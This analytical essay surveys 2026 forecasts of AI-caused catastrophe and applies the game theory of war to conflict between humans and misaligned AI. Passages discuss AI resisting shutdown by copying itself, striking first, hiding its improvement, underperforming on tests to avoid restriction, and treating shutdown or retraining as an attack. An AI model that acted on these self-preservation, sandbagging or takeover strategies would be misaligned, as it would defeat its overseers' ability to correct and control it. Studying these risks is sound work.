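The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe of the same scale. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall medians and the answers of four leading AI models.

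| Median chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, 10 September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute asked different people in 2022, so the experts' 5% doesn't show a fall from that year's 12%. The estimated risk by 2050 differs fivefold depending on how fast AI progresses. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI.

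*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 models, and the figure in its title matches the median that researchers gave in 2024. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the models were trained on a great deal of human argument about P(doom), probably including the surveys above.

Experts and forecasters give smaller disasters far higher probabilities. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. They thought that if nothing changed, 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. The survey's examples of a catastrophe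 were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause the second without killing anyone, so these estimates don't necessarily contradict the 0.3% figure.

### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He considers the risk from current chatbots low but worries about a superintelligence emerging once AI systems improve themselves, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence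 Could Kill Humans* (2026).

The end of the decade is about 2030, while the next decade runs until 2036. The press soon merged the two statements. The Irish Times reported that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had forecast a chance of more than 10% by the next World Cup. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) said "this decade", although the article itself reported Hubinger's words correctly.

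Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. He was judging a number already in circulation, so his 10% hardly counts as an independent estimate. Hinton had also complained on CNN that such estimates are gut feelings, and Yann LeCun makes the same criticism. Christiano gave no new percentage, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

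Other estimates were higher, but usually came with a condition or without a date. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Max Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if companies raced without restraint, a forecast about control rather than deaths. Sources can also describe the same person's estimate differently. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a 25% estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a chance of extinction, while International Business Times gives his range as 10–25% and calls the outcome civilisational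 catastrophe.

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between Hubinger and the forecasting panel. Anyone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2036 must also think it has at least a 10% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity by then. The median expert on the panel gave that less severe outcome a 2% chance by 2050.

### Why the groups disagree

People disagree partly because they compare AI with different things. Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar to the one they want to predict, and use how often those events ended badly as a first guess. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tries several classes. One compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the arrival of a much cleverer species. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached them, and the paper's weighted average for extinction over fifty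 years in this class is 6.7%. Another class groups AI with other things that might wipe out humanity, such as asteroids and bioterrorism. The average there is 0.005%, more than a thousand times lower.

Past inventions fall in between, and the estimate depends on how many of them count as threatening. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a standard assumption for events nobody has yet observed. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the next one has a 0.5/(n + 1) probability of causing extinction. That is about 6% with seven earlier inventions on the list and 0.6% with 81. Nobody can say which list is right, because deciding what counts as a threatening invention takes judgment. The list also can't include an invention that caused extinction, since nobody would be around to add it.

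His overall estimate of the chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He estimates that AI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources. He calls the exercise rough, and the ranges are wide enough to include the estimates of most sceptics and many pessimists. Still, they suggest that AI is much more likely to end up with a large share of what people now control than to kill everyone.

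People also disagree about cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues compared each optimistic conclusion about existential risk in a set of podcast interviews with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true, compared with 37% for conclusions about jobs. Like LeCun and Yampolskiy, the speakers differed mostly over causes and forecasts, and much less over values. This is mildly encouraging because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a moral commitment. But the study covers only the reasons guests gave on one podcast, which may not be their actual reasons for holding their views.

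The results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers to take its latest survey, and about a tenth replied. It thinks the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about how far the field will go. Attitudes to risk could bias the sample in either direction. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The extreme case is the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, whose median answer before anyone spoke was around 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In 2026 the nonprofit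 Palisade Research released twelve interviews with current and former AI company staff, and it admits that they are also a selected group, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few tournament participants changed their minds, even though they were paid for persuading others. The institute then held a smaller, more intensive debate among 22 people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%, and that neither group changed its estimate much. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might reduce their disagreement. The best one they found was expected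 to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

The two groups in the same debate were surprisingly close when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including very low well-being and a large fall in population. The sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon things could go badly and whether the outcome would be as bad as extinction.

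### What a good or bad record shows

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI progress. The institute's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. More recent forecasts may also be too low. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The following year, Alpöge announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Claude's help, though it is debatable whether this counts as AI solving it.

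This is a good reason to give more weight to rapid progress, and the panel's answers give a rough idea of the effect. Moving from the slow world to the rapid one raises the experts' figure for 2100 from 2% to 10%, still far below 50%. People who correctly predicted the speed of AI have earned some trust about speed, but whether a very capable system would turn on people, and whether people could stop it, are separate questions that can't be settled with benchmarks. By 2026 superforecasters also no longer expected slower progress than the experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts did.

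Forecasters also can't build up a track record on extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, tests people by getting a precise prediction, setting a deadline and waiting. That is little use for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. If humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that will also be weak evidence about whose forecasts were better. The superforecasters of 2022 gave that outcome a 98% chance and the AI experts 88%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 98/88, or about 1.1.

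Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reposted in 2026, argues that a probability has no authority unless a tested method produced it, and that a government owes the public an explanation before it restricts anyone's freedom. They are right that "10%" on its own explains nothing, but a government that does nothing is also acting on an untested guess about the risk. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions vary widely because "we are clueless", yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. It is hard to see what justifies the second opinion if people are clueless.

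Tetlock and the institute hope to learn something from smaller disasters, which happen often enough to be counted. On their new dashboard, AI models forecast losses starting at about a thousand lives or a billion pounds, and Harford thinks people might learn something about the larger risks from these forecasts. This would work best for accidents and misuse, where small disasters probably become more common before large ones, and much less well for a takeover by a system that avoided causing trouble until it was sure of winning.

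## Why humans and AI might fight when both would lose by it

A conflict of interests between humans and AI would not be enough to explain a war, since most conflicts end in some kind of settlement. War destroys things both sides want, so if they could foresee the result, they would do better to agree to it without fighting. James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state, addressed this puzzle in his best-known work, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that explaining a war requires showing both why it might look attractive to a leader and what stops the two sides from finding a deal they would both prefer.

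In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can reason about what people will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He thinks there is a significant chance that these systems and people would go to war even if both sides acted rationally, because much of what usually prevents war would be missing.

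### The range of possible deals

Suppose A and B are in dispute over something worth 1, such as the world's computing power. If they fight, A wins it all with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, but the war destroys a share d of it. On average, A gets p(1 − d) from war and B gets (1 − p)(1 − d). A will therefore accept any share of at least p(1 − d). B will let A have up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), because beyond that B would do better to fight. The shares between these two limits are the bargaining range.

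If A's chance of winning (p) is 0.5 and war would destroy 0.2 of what is at stake (d), each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. Any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both. The width of this range is always d, because a deal saves what the war would have destroyed. Even if p is 0.9, the range runs from 0.72 to 0.92, so B gets a small share but still more than it expects from war. Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which in the first example is 0.4 and would leave no range. The political scientist Robert Powell uses the same notation and gets the payoffs right.

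Some things are hard to divide, such as a throne that two princes claim. Fearon points out that people can often solve this problem with money or a lottery, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a lottery that gives each side the same chance of taking the whole prize as it would have in a war. Nothing would be destroyed, but it is hard to get the loser to accept the result. This could matter for an AI system whose goal required nearly everything, so that half was worth almost nothing to it. A lottery would suit such a system better than a war, but it could hardly expect humanity to hand over the planet if humanity lost.

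Powell concludes that rational opponents fight for two basic reasons. They may have different information about each other, or they may be unable to rely on each other to keep a deal.

### When the two sides expect different results

Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.7, while B believes A's chance is 0.4. If d is again 0.2, A demands at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. B puts its own chance at 0.6, so it demands at least 0.48. The demands add up to 1.04, but there is only 1 to divide. More generally, no deal exists when A's estimate of p exceeds B's by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 here.

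Goldstein gives several reasons why people would find it hard to judge their chances in a war against AI. No formula converts an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. The fighting might be over information or control of the internet, where there is little past experience to go on, and germs that kill people would not affect software. Developers understand little about how a trained system will pursue its goals, and it may behave unexpectedly in a new setting. AI would also make decisions much faster than people do. Unlike many states at war, humans and AI have never fought each other before.

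Two sides that had no idea who would win could still make a deal, because both might put the odds at 50%. Goldstein therefore has to explain why their estimates would differ. He suggests that AI systems may analyse the same data in quite different ways, and that many people may never accept that an AI system is an agent. A leader who thinks of AI as a docile tool will put the chance of human victory at 100% and see no need to bargain. Each side would also have an incentive to bluff.

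Of these reasons, only bluffing fits Fearon's theory. He makes the standard assumption that fully rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so on his account the other two are limits or failures of rationality. They fit awkwardly with Goldstein's claim that war could come even if both sides played their best strategies. But they may be the most realistic part of Goldstein's argument, since many people already talk about AI as if it could never be an opponent.

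Two sides with different information could in principle share it, but they may have reasons not to. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. The Russians were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it claimed to be stronger than they thought, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, the plan might have failed. Similarly, an AI system that had found an unknown flaw in military networks could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which people would then repair. It might also have a reason to do badly in earlier tests, if a high score would lead its developers to restrict it.

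People might even knowingly risk war. Suppose they know that an AI system's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.6, and consider the two equally likely. With d at 0.2, an offer of 0.48 would satisfy the system in either case and leave people with 0.52. An offer of 0.24 would satisfy only a weak system. People would then keep 0.76 half the time and fight a strong system the other half, which is worth 0.32 to them. The average is 0.54, slightly more than the 0.52 from the safe offer, so they would choose an even chance of war. A strong system could not prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement. The numbers are invented, but Fearon shows that this kind of gamble can be rational under very broad conditions.

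Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work inside, and war games that include AI. These would probably reduce disagreement, but better information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more confident about what Hitler wanted, and less willing to accommodate him. A reliable forecast that AI would soon be much stronger could also give people a reason to fight, even if the AI systems agreed with every figure in it.

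### When one side is getting stronger

In a simple two-round example, something worth 1 is at stake in each round. The AI side's chance of winning a war is 0.1 in the first round and 0.9 in the second. War destroys a fifth of what is at stake, and the winner of a first-round war keeps what is left from both rounds. If people fight in the first round, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44.

If people keep the peace, the AI side can give them at most the whole unit in the first round. In the second round, the AI side could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from war, so it will not settle for less, and people get at most 0.28. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.28 to them, so they attack.

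Both sides lose by going to war. The AI side can expect only 0.16 from it, so it would promise people half of the second unit to prevent it. People would then have 1.5 and the AI side 0.5. But by the second round the AI side would be strong enough to take back most of what it had promised. People can foresee this, so they can't rely on the promise. If the AI side's chance in the second round were q instead of 0.9, the most people could get from peace would be 2 − 0.8q. A peaceful deal is possible when q is below 0.7, because peace can then give people more than the 1.44 they expect from war.

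The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose there are three rounds, so that war at the start is worth 2.16 to people. If the AI side's chance of winning jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first round and stays there, people can get at most 1.56 from peace. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, they can get up to 2.2, which is just enough to prevent war. A slower rise gives the AI side more time to make concessions to people before it becomes strong enough to stop.

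Short examples like these make peace look easier than it may be, because the first concession is a large part of everything at stake. Powell considers a dispute with no final round, where both sides care about the distant future almost as much as the present, so one early concession counts for very little. If d is 0.2, a single jump of more than 0.25 in the rising side's chance of winning is enough to cause war. People who thought mainly about their descendants might be harder to satisfy with an early concession than people who thought about the next ten years.

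Fearon adds that the declining side may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In the two-round example, people fight to avoid living on 0.28.

Goldstein expects AI to grow stronger because models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to build their successors. The sudden gains worry him most because they leave the least time for bargaining. As evidence for them, he cites models that went abruptly from failing a benchmark to passing it as their training grew. But a sudden gain on a benchmark may not bring a sudden gain in the chance of winning a war, which also depends on chips, electricity and weapons. Goldstein also counts better AI as a gain for the AI side, although some of it would presumably work for people. If loyal systems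 improved as fast as disloyal ones, each side's odds of winning might hardly change.

An AI system that understood the danger might strike first or hide how fast it was improving. It would also have a reason to accept limits on its own growth, because a rising power that gives up some of its new strength may avoid an attack. Proposals to cap AI capabilities are based on the same logic.

### Self-improvement and the off-switch

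Some disputes are hard to settle because whoever gets the disputed thing also becomes stronger. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured in 1967, are a standard example, since holding high ground gives an army an advantage in the next war. Goldstein thinks disputes over AI would often be like this. An AI system would want the freedom to improve itself, by the logic of instrumental convergence, and people would want to forbid self-improvement because it would make the system stronger. Allowing even a little self-improvement would shift some power to the system, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise.

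*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) studies this kind of dispute, using territory as the example. Its results suggest that compromise is possible but may not be safe. If each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the two sides do not fight, because the side losing ground prefers to concede a little more territory each time. The concessions stop at a stable division if extra territory adds little military strength, but if it adds a lot, they can continue until the weaker side has almost nothing left.

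For AI, the slices might be yearly increases in the computing power a system is allowed to use to improve itself. No single increase would be worth a war, but after thirty of them people might have no say in anything. This gradual disempowerment would happen through bargaining, without either side fighting or breaking a promise.

In Fearon's model, war becomes possible again when a concession suddenly changes the odds, as when an army gains a foothold across a river. An off-switch seems closer to this case, because it either works or it doesn't. A system that accepts one is weaker in every later negotiation, and would become much stronger by removing it. A switch that could only pause a system, not delete it, would put less of what the system wants at risk, but people could still win most arguments by threatening to use it.

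The off-switch also gives an advantage to whichever side moves first. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of winning if it copies itself to other computers before people act, but a 10% chance if they switch it off first. With d at 0.2, the AI needs a share of at least 0.48 to hold back, and people need at least 0.72. No division can give both sides that much, although both would prefer many divisions to war. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

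He doubts that the advantage of going first often causes wars on its own. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage mostly narrows the range of deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. His argument may be less reassuring about AI, since a new model could create an advantage that did not exist the week before.

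### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also asks what would happen after fighting began. Most wars stay limited in some way. For example, armies stop at a border or leave their worst weapons unused. He models the choice of whether to limit the fighting as the game below, in which the first number in each pair is the payoff for humans.

| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
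| Humans fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Humans fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If people expect the AI side to hold back, they do best to hold back too, which gets them 0.4 instead of 0.3. If they expect total war, they do best to fight, which gets them 0.1 instead of 0. The same is true for the AI side, so mutual restraint and total war are both stable once each side expects them. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

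The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents can agree on limits in war without talking by using focal points, dividing lines so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice them. When people win a prize only if they all name the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. In war, a shoreline or a complete ban on gas or nuclear weapons can serve the same purpose. A limit such as "only a few small nuclear weapons" would be much harder to maintain, because no particular number stands out.

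Schelling also thought it important that each side could respond to a violation in kind. One country spares another's cities partly to protect its own. Goldstein fears that AI systems would have nothing similar to protect.

| Limit that people use | Nearest counterpart for AI | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing civilians | AI systems that take no part in the fighting | A general-purpose system could join in at any time |
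| Sparing cities | Data centres | Some may stand inside human cities |
| Stopping at a border | The computers that each side controls | Software can move, and distance does little to weaken it |
| Banning biological weapons | None | Germs do not infect software |

Goldstein points out that people might be unable to attack AI systems without killing civilians near data centres. But an AI system that ran on computers in a city would also have a reason not to destroy that city. The ban on nuclear weapons might survive too, because a nuclear explosion would wreck a data centre and the power lines that supply it. Goldstein suggests, however, that nuclear weapons may be no more dangerous to AI than other weapons. The electricity grid is perhaps the best candidate for a new focal point, since both sides would need it.

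People could also try to create focal points deliberately. Goldstein favours a clear separation between civilian and military AI systems. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal for published "price lists", which for AI might state in advance which data centre people would destroy if AI destroyed a particular city. This would work only if the AI side cared about losing the data centre, and a system with copies elsewhere might care little. Goldstein also suggests giving AI its own territory, so that there would be a border to fight over.

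Fearon is sceptical of such explanations. He thinks that if both sides prefer a limited war, they should be able to say so and agree on the limits. Goldstein calls missing focal points a commitment problem, but in his game neither side gains by breaking an agreement that it expects the other to keep. People and AI systems could talk to each other, but they might lack a limit whose violation both could recognise. A promise to attack only military systems means little if every system can switch between civilian and military work within seconds.

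A war without limits would be more destructive, but it might also be less likely to start. In the bargaining model, greater destruction (a higher d) widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If people and AI systems both expected any fight to become total, they would have more reason to avoid starting one.

### How far the model reaches

Goldstein applies the theory only to AI with roughly human-level power, because a far stronger system would lose so little by fighting that it might have no reason to bargain.

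The arithmetic changes gradually, however. Suppose the AI side has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy 1% of what is at stake. The AI side will not accept less than 98.01% of the total, and people will let it have up to 99.01%. A deal is still possible, but it leaves people only between about 1% and 2%. That might be enough for them to live very comfortably, but the deal would be fragile. If people put their own chance of winning at 3% instead of 1%, they would ask for nearly 3% of the total, and the two sides' demands would add up to more than 100%. And if the AI side kept growing, even the 1% would soon be open to renegotiation.

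People would do much better if war did more damage to the AI side. If the AI side still had a 99% chance of victory but war destroyed a fifth of everything, it would accept as little as 79.2% of the total, and people could get up to about a fifth. A system that still needed people to run its power stations might be in this position, and trade could have a similar effect by giving it more to lose.

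In the comments on Goldstein's forum post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, one reader doubts that human-level power is as wide a middle range as Goldstein assumes. If AI passes through it in a few months, his theory will apply only during those months. Goldstein's own argument has some tension here, because the rapid growth that makes a power shift so dangerous would also move AI quickly out of the range he studies. War might still be most likely in those months, since people would know that their chances were getting worse.

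The theory also does not predict particular wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining any one war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Disagreement and shifting power are common between states that never fight. Goldstein's argument is therefore a reason to worry about certain conditions, but it cannot give a probability to compare with the forecasts.

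### Who would make the deal

The examples so far treat humanity as one party and AI as another. Another commenter on Goldstein's post thinks neither is likely to be so united. Fearon also treats each state as a single party, although he considers it very important in practice that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Goldstein similarly suggests that a government might attack AI systems to distract voters who had lost their jobs, much as some scholars think Argentina's rulers used the Falklands war in 1982. Powell shows that rivalry within a country can also cause a war that a united country would have avoided, because a faction that expects to lose influence at home may prefer to fight while it still has some.

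Goldstein thinks AI systems might not need a government. They could vote online, pool money and punish defectors with cyberattacks. They could also fight as guerrillas inside an existing state without much coordination. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a message board to coordinate, but joining an attack is easier than keeping a promise for twenty years. A treaty between people and AI would need someone who could stop every copy and every successor from breaking it.

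One of Goldstein's remedies could make this harder. He suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, so that they would struggle to act together. In an example he borrows from Schelling, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members cannot coordinate. Differences between the systems would help people in a fight, but might also leave nobody who could make peace on the systems' behalf. Humanity has a similar problem, since an agreement by one government would not stop a company in another country from building a new system that had not agreed to it.

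A third commenter objects that a disaster caused by AI might be more like a hurricane than a war, and nobody can negotiate with a hurricane. The objection is fair for a system that causes harm by accident. It is less convincing for the systems Goldstein describes, because a system that plans around what people will do should also respond to what they offer. The greater danger may be that people assume they can't negotiate with such a system and never make it an offer.

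### Whether AI systems could bind themselves

If the AI side in the two-round example could make a promise it could not break, people would have no reason to attack. *A high-level model of AI bargaining (2026)* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that people cannot. A system could hand its decisions to a program that other systems could inspect. It could also make its commitment depend on theirs. For instance, it might accept an even split with anyone whose program did the same and fight anyone whose program demanded more.

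The post discusses bargaining between AI systems, and even there binding commitments do not guarantee peace. One system might commit to demanding 50% while the other commits to demanding 70%. Each would have an incentive to commit early, so that the other had to give way, and might refuse to look at the other's commitments to avoid being influenced by them. A commenter proposes a gentler rule, in which each side punishes an excessive demand by destroying a little of what the other takes. By the commenter's calculation, two systems that each insisted on 51% would end up with 47% each, which is wasteful but far better than a war.

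The post assumes that there is no private information and that every commitment is fully credible, which are large assumptions for a deal between AI and people. A system could show people a program that would make it share the second unit, but they would have to be sure that it ran that program, had no hidden copies and could not rewrite itself later. Today's developers cannot establish any of this by examining a model's inner workings. They might have to use other AI systems to check, and then they would need to trust those systems.

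People would also have to make promises, and they have no program that an AI system could inspect to check whether they will keep them. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch in return for a guarantee of fair use would depend on governments that change every few years and companies that may go bankrupt or change owners.

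## Trade, property and contract rights for AI systems

People who distrust each other can still do business if a court will hold them to their contracts. An AI system cannot go to court, because current law treats it as the property of the company that made it. The company can promise the system a reward and then break the promise without penalty. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes a war between people and AI systems more likely. They want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies already do. Their aim is to protect people, so the proposal does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

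Like Goldstein's theory of war, the proposal is meant for misaligned AI systems of roughly human-level power, though with a wide margin on either side. People can control weaker systems without offering them anything.

### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein begin with a game that models how people and AI systems interact under today's law. Each chooses whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The first number in each pair is the payoff for people.

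| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the AI systems attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI systems hold back, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI systems face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had held back.

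Salib and Goldstein count shutting an AI system down, retraining it or controlling it completely as attacks by people, since each would stop it from pursuing its goals. Software companies routinely replace old products. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than one whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will want to replace it. The owner keeps the profit from the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the old system fights back. Threatening to punish the system would not deter it, because it already expects to be deleted.

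In this simplified game, each side has only two moves, so neither can offer the other a share within the bargaining range. Salib and Goldstein also assume that striking first brings a large advantage, and that a limited attack makes no sense because the victim would regroup and retaliate. They acknowledge that other games might fit, including one in which neither side wants to attack unless it expects an attack. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it is not evidence that people and AI systems will actually face a prisoner's dilemma.

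### A right not to be deleted

One possible remedy is to forbid people from deleting AI systems without good reason. People could still make a system work mostly for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. Salib and Goldstein suppose that a system that submitted to being exploited would then get 1,500 instead of nothing, and people would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The system would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither side would have a reason to change course and nobody would attack.

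This works only because a lone attack is worth as much as 5,000. If it were worth 3,999, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the remedy would fail. The system needs more than 1,000 to submit, and giving it that much would leave people with less than 2,999. People would rather leave the system alone and have 3,000, but the system would then gain by attacking them. More generally, if a lone attack is worth L, people must give up more than 1,000 but less than L − 3,000, which is possible only if L is above 4,000. Nobody could measure the gains from a war with AI precisely enough to know whether they exceeded that threshold.

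Even when the remedy works, people are safe only while they exploit the AI systems. If people became kinder and left the systems alone, the systems could get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept this strange result, though it may reflect the game's simplicity more than any real danger in treating AI systems kindly.

AI systems would also find it hard to trust that the right will last, because whatever it gives them is taken from people. A more generous right would give people more to gain by repealing it. If people expected the systems to become stronger, they would have a further reason to repeal it while they could.

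### What contracts add

A contract can leave both sides better off, so keeping it is less of a sacrifice. In the paper's example of an ordinary sale, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets a payoff of 5, and the seller gets 0. Without a court to enforce the contract, neither side dares to go first, so no sale happens and each gets 1. If a court makes cheats pay damages, the payoff from cheating is only 2, while an honest sale gives each side 3.

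No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because after the war there might be nobody left to sue and no court to hear the case. Smaller promises are enforceable. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and either side could sue if the other failed to deliver. An attack would end all such deals. At 3 points each, 1,667 deals are worth slightly more than the 5,000 from a lone attack, so the game becomes:

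| | AI systems attack | AI systems trade |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This calculation treats a deal in the distant future as certain and as valuable as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but more deals would not always be enough. If each deal has a chance q of being followed by another, their total expected value is 3/(1 − q), which exceeds 5,000 only if q is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, both sides would have to be at least 80% confident that trade would last another year.

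The game also gives an attacker the same 5,000 whenever it attacks, so profits from past deals count as a reason for peace. In practice, an AI system could keep those profits and attack anyway, so at any moment it should compare the gains from attacking only with those from future trade.

Whether peace is worth more than attacking can depend on how likely trade is to continue. The numbers in this example are invented, not taken from Salib and Goldstein. Suppose peace is worth 3,000 to each side, as before, and each round of trade adds 200. If each round has a 0.95 chance of being followed by another, the expected value of trade is 200/(1 − 0.95) = 4,000. Peace is then worth 7,000 in total, more than the 5,000 from a lone attack. If the chance is 0.85, trade adds only about 1,333, and peace is worth about 4,333, less than the attack. The chance has to be above 0.9 for peace to be worth more.

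AI systems might therefore attack while everyone was still obeying the law, if they expected the next government to repeal it. People might likewise attack if they expected the systems to stop needing them.

### Why trust still matters

Trade does not remove the danger of mutual attack. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, so if both sides expect war, each does better by fighting.

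How much trust the two sides need depends on how much trade is worth. If peace is worth 7,000, a side should trade as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below two-thirds. If peace is worth only 5,100, attacking becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds one in eleven. Salib and Goldstein are optimistic because they expect the gains from trade to be very large. But the requirement in their table, that peace be worth more than 5,000, is not enough to support that optimism. A side that thinks an attack is as likely as not would choose to trade only if peace were worth more than 6,000.

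They suggest giving AI systems these rights early, before the systems are dangerous, because paying a weak system that people could exploit would show that people meant to cooperate. But they would wait until AI systems can use the rights to their own benefit. Today's systems make foolish bargains, and most American states don't enforce contracts made by children, who might do the same.

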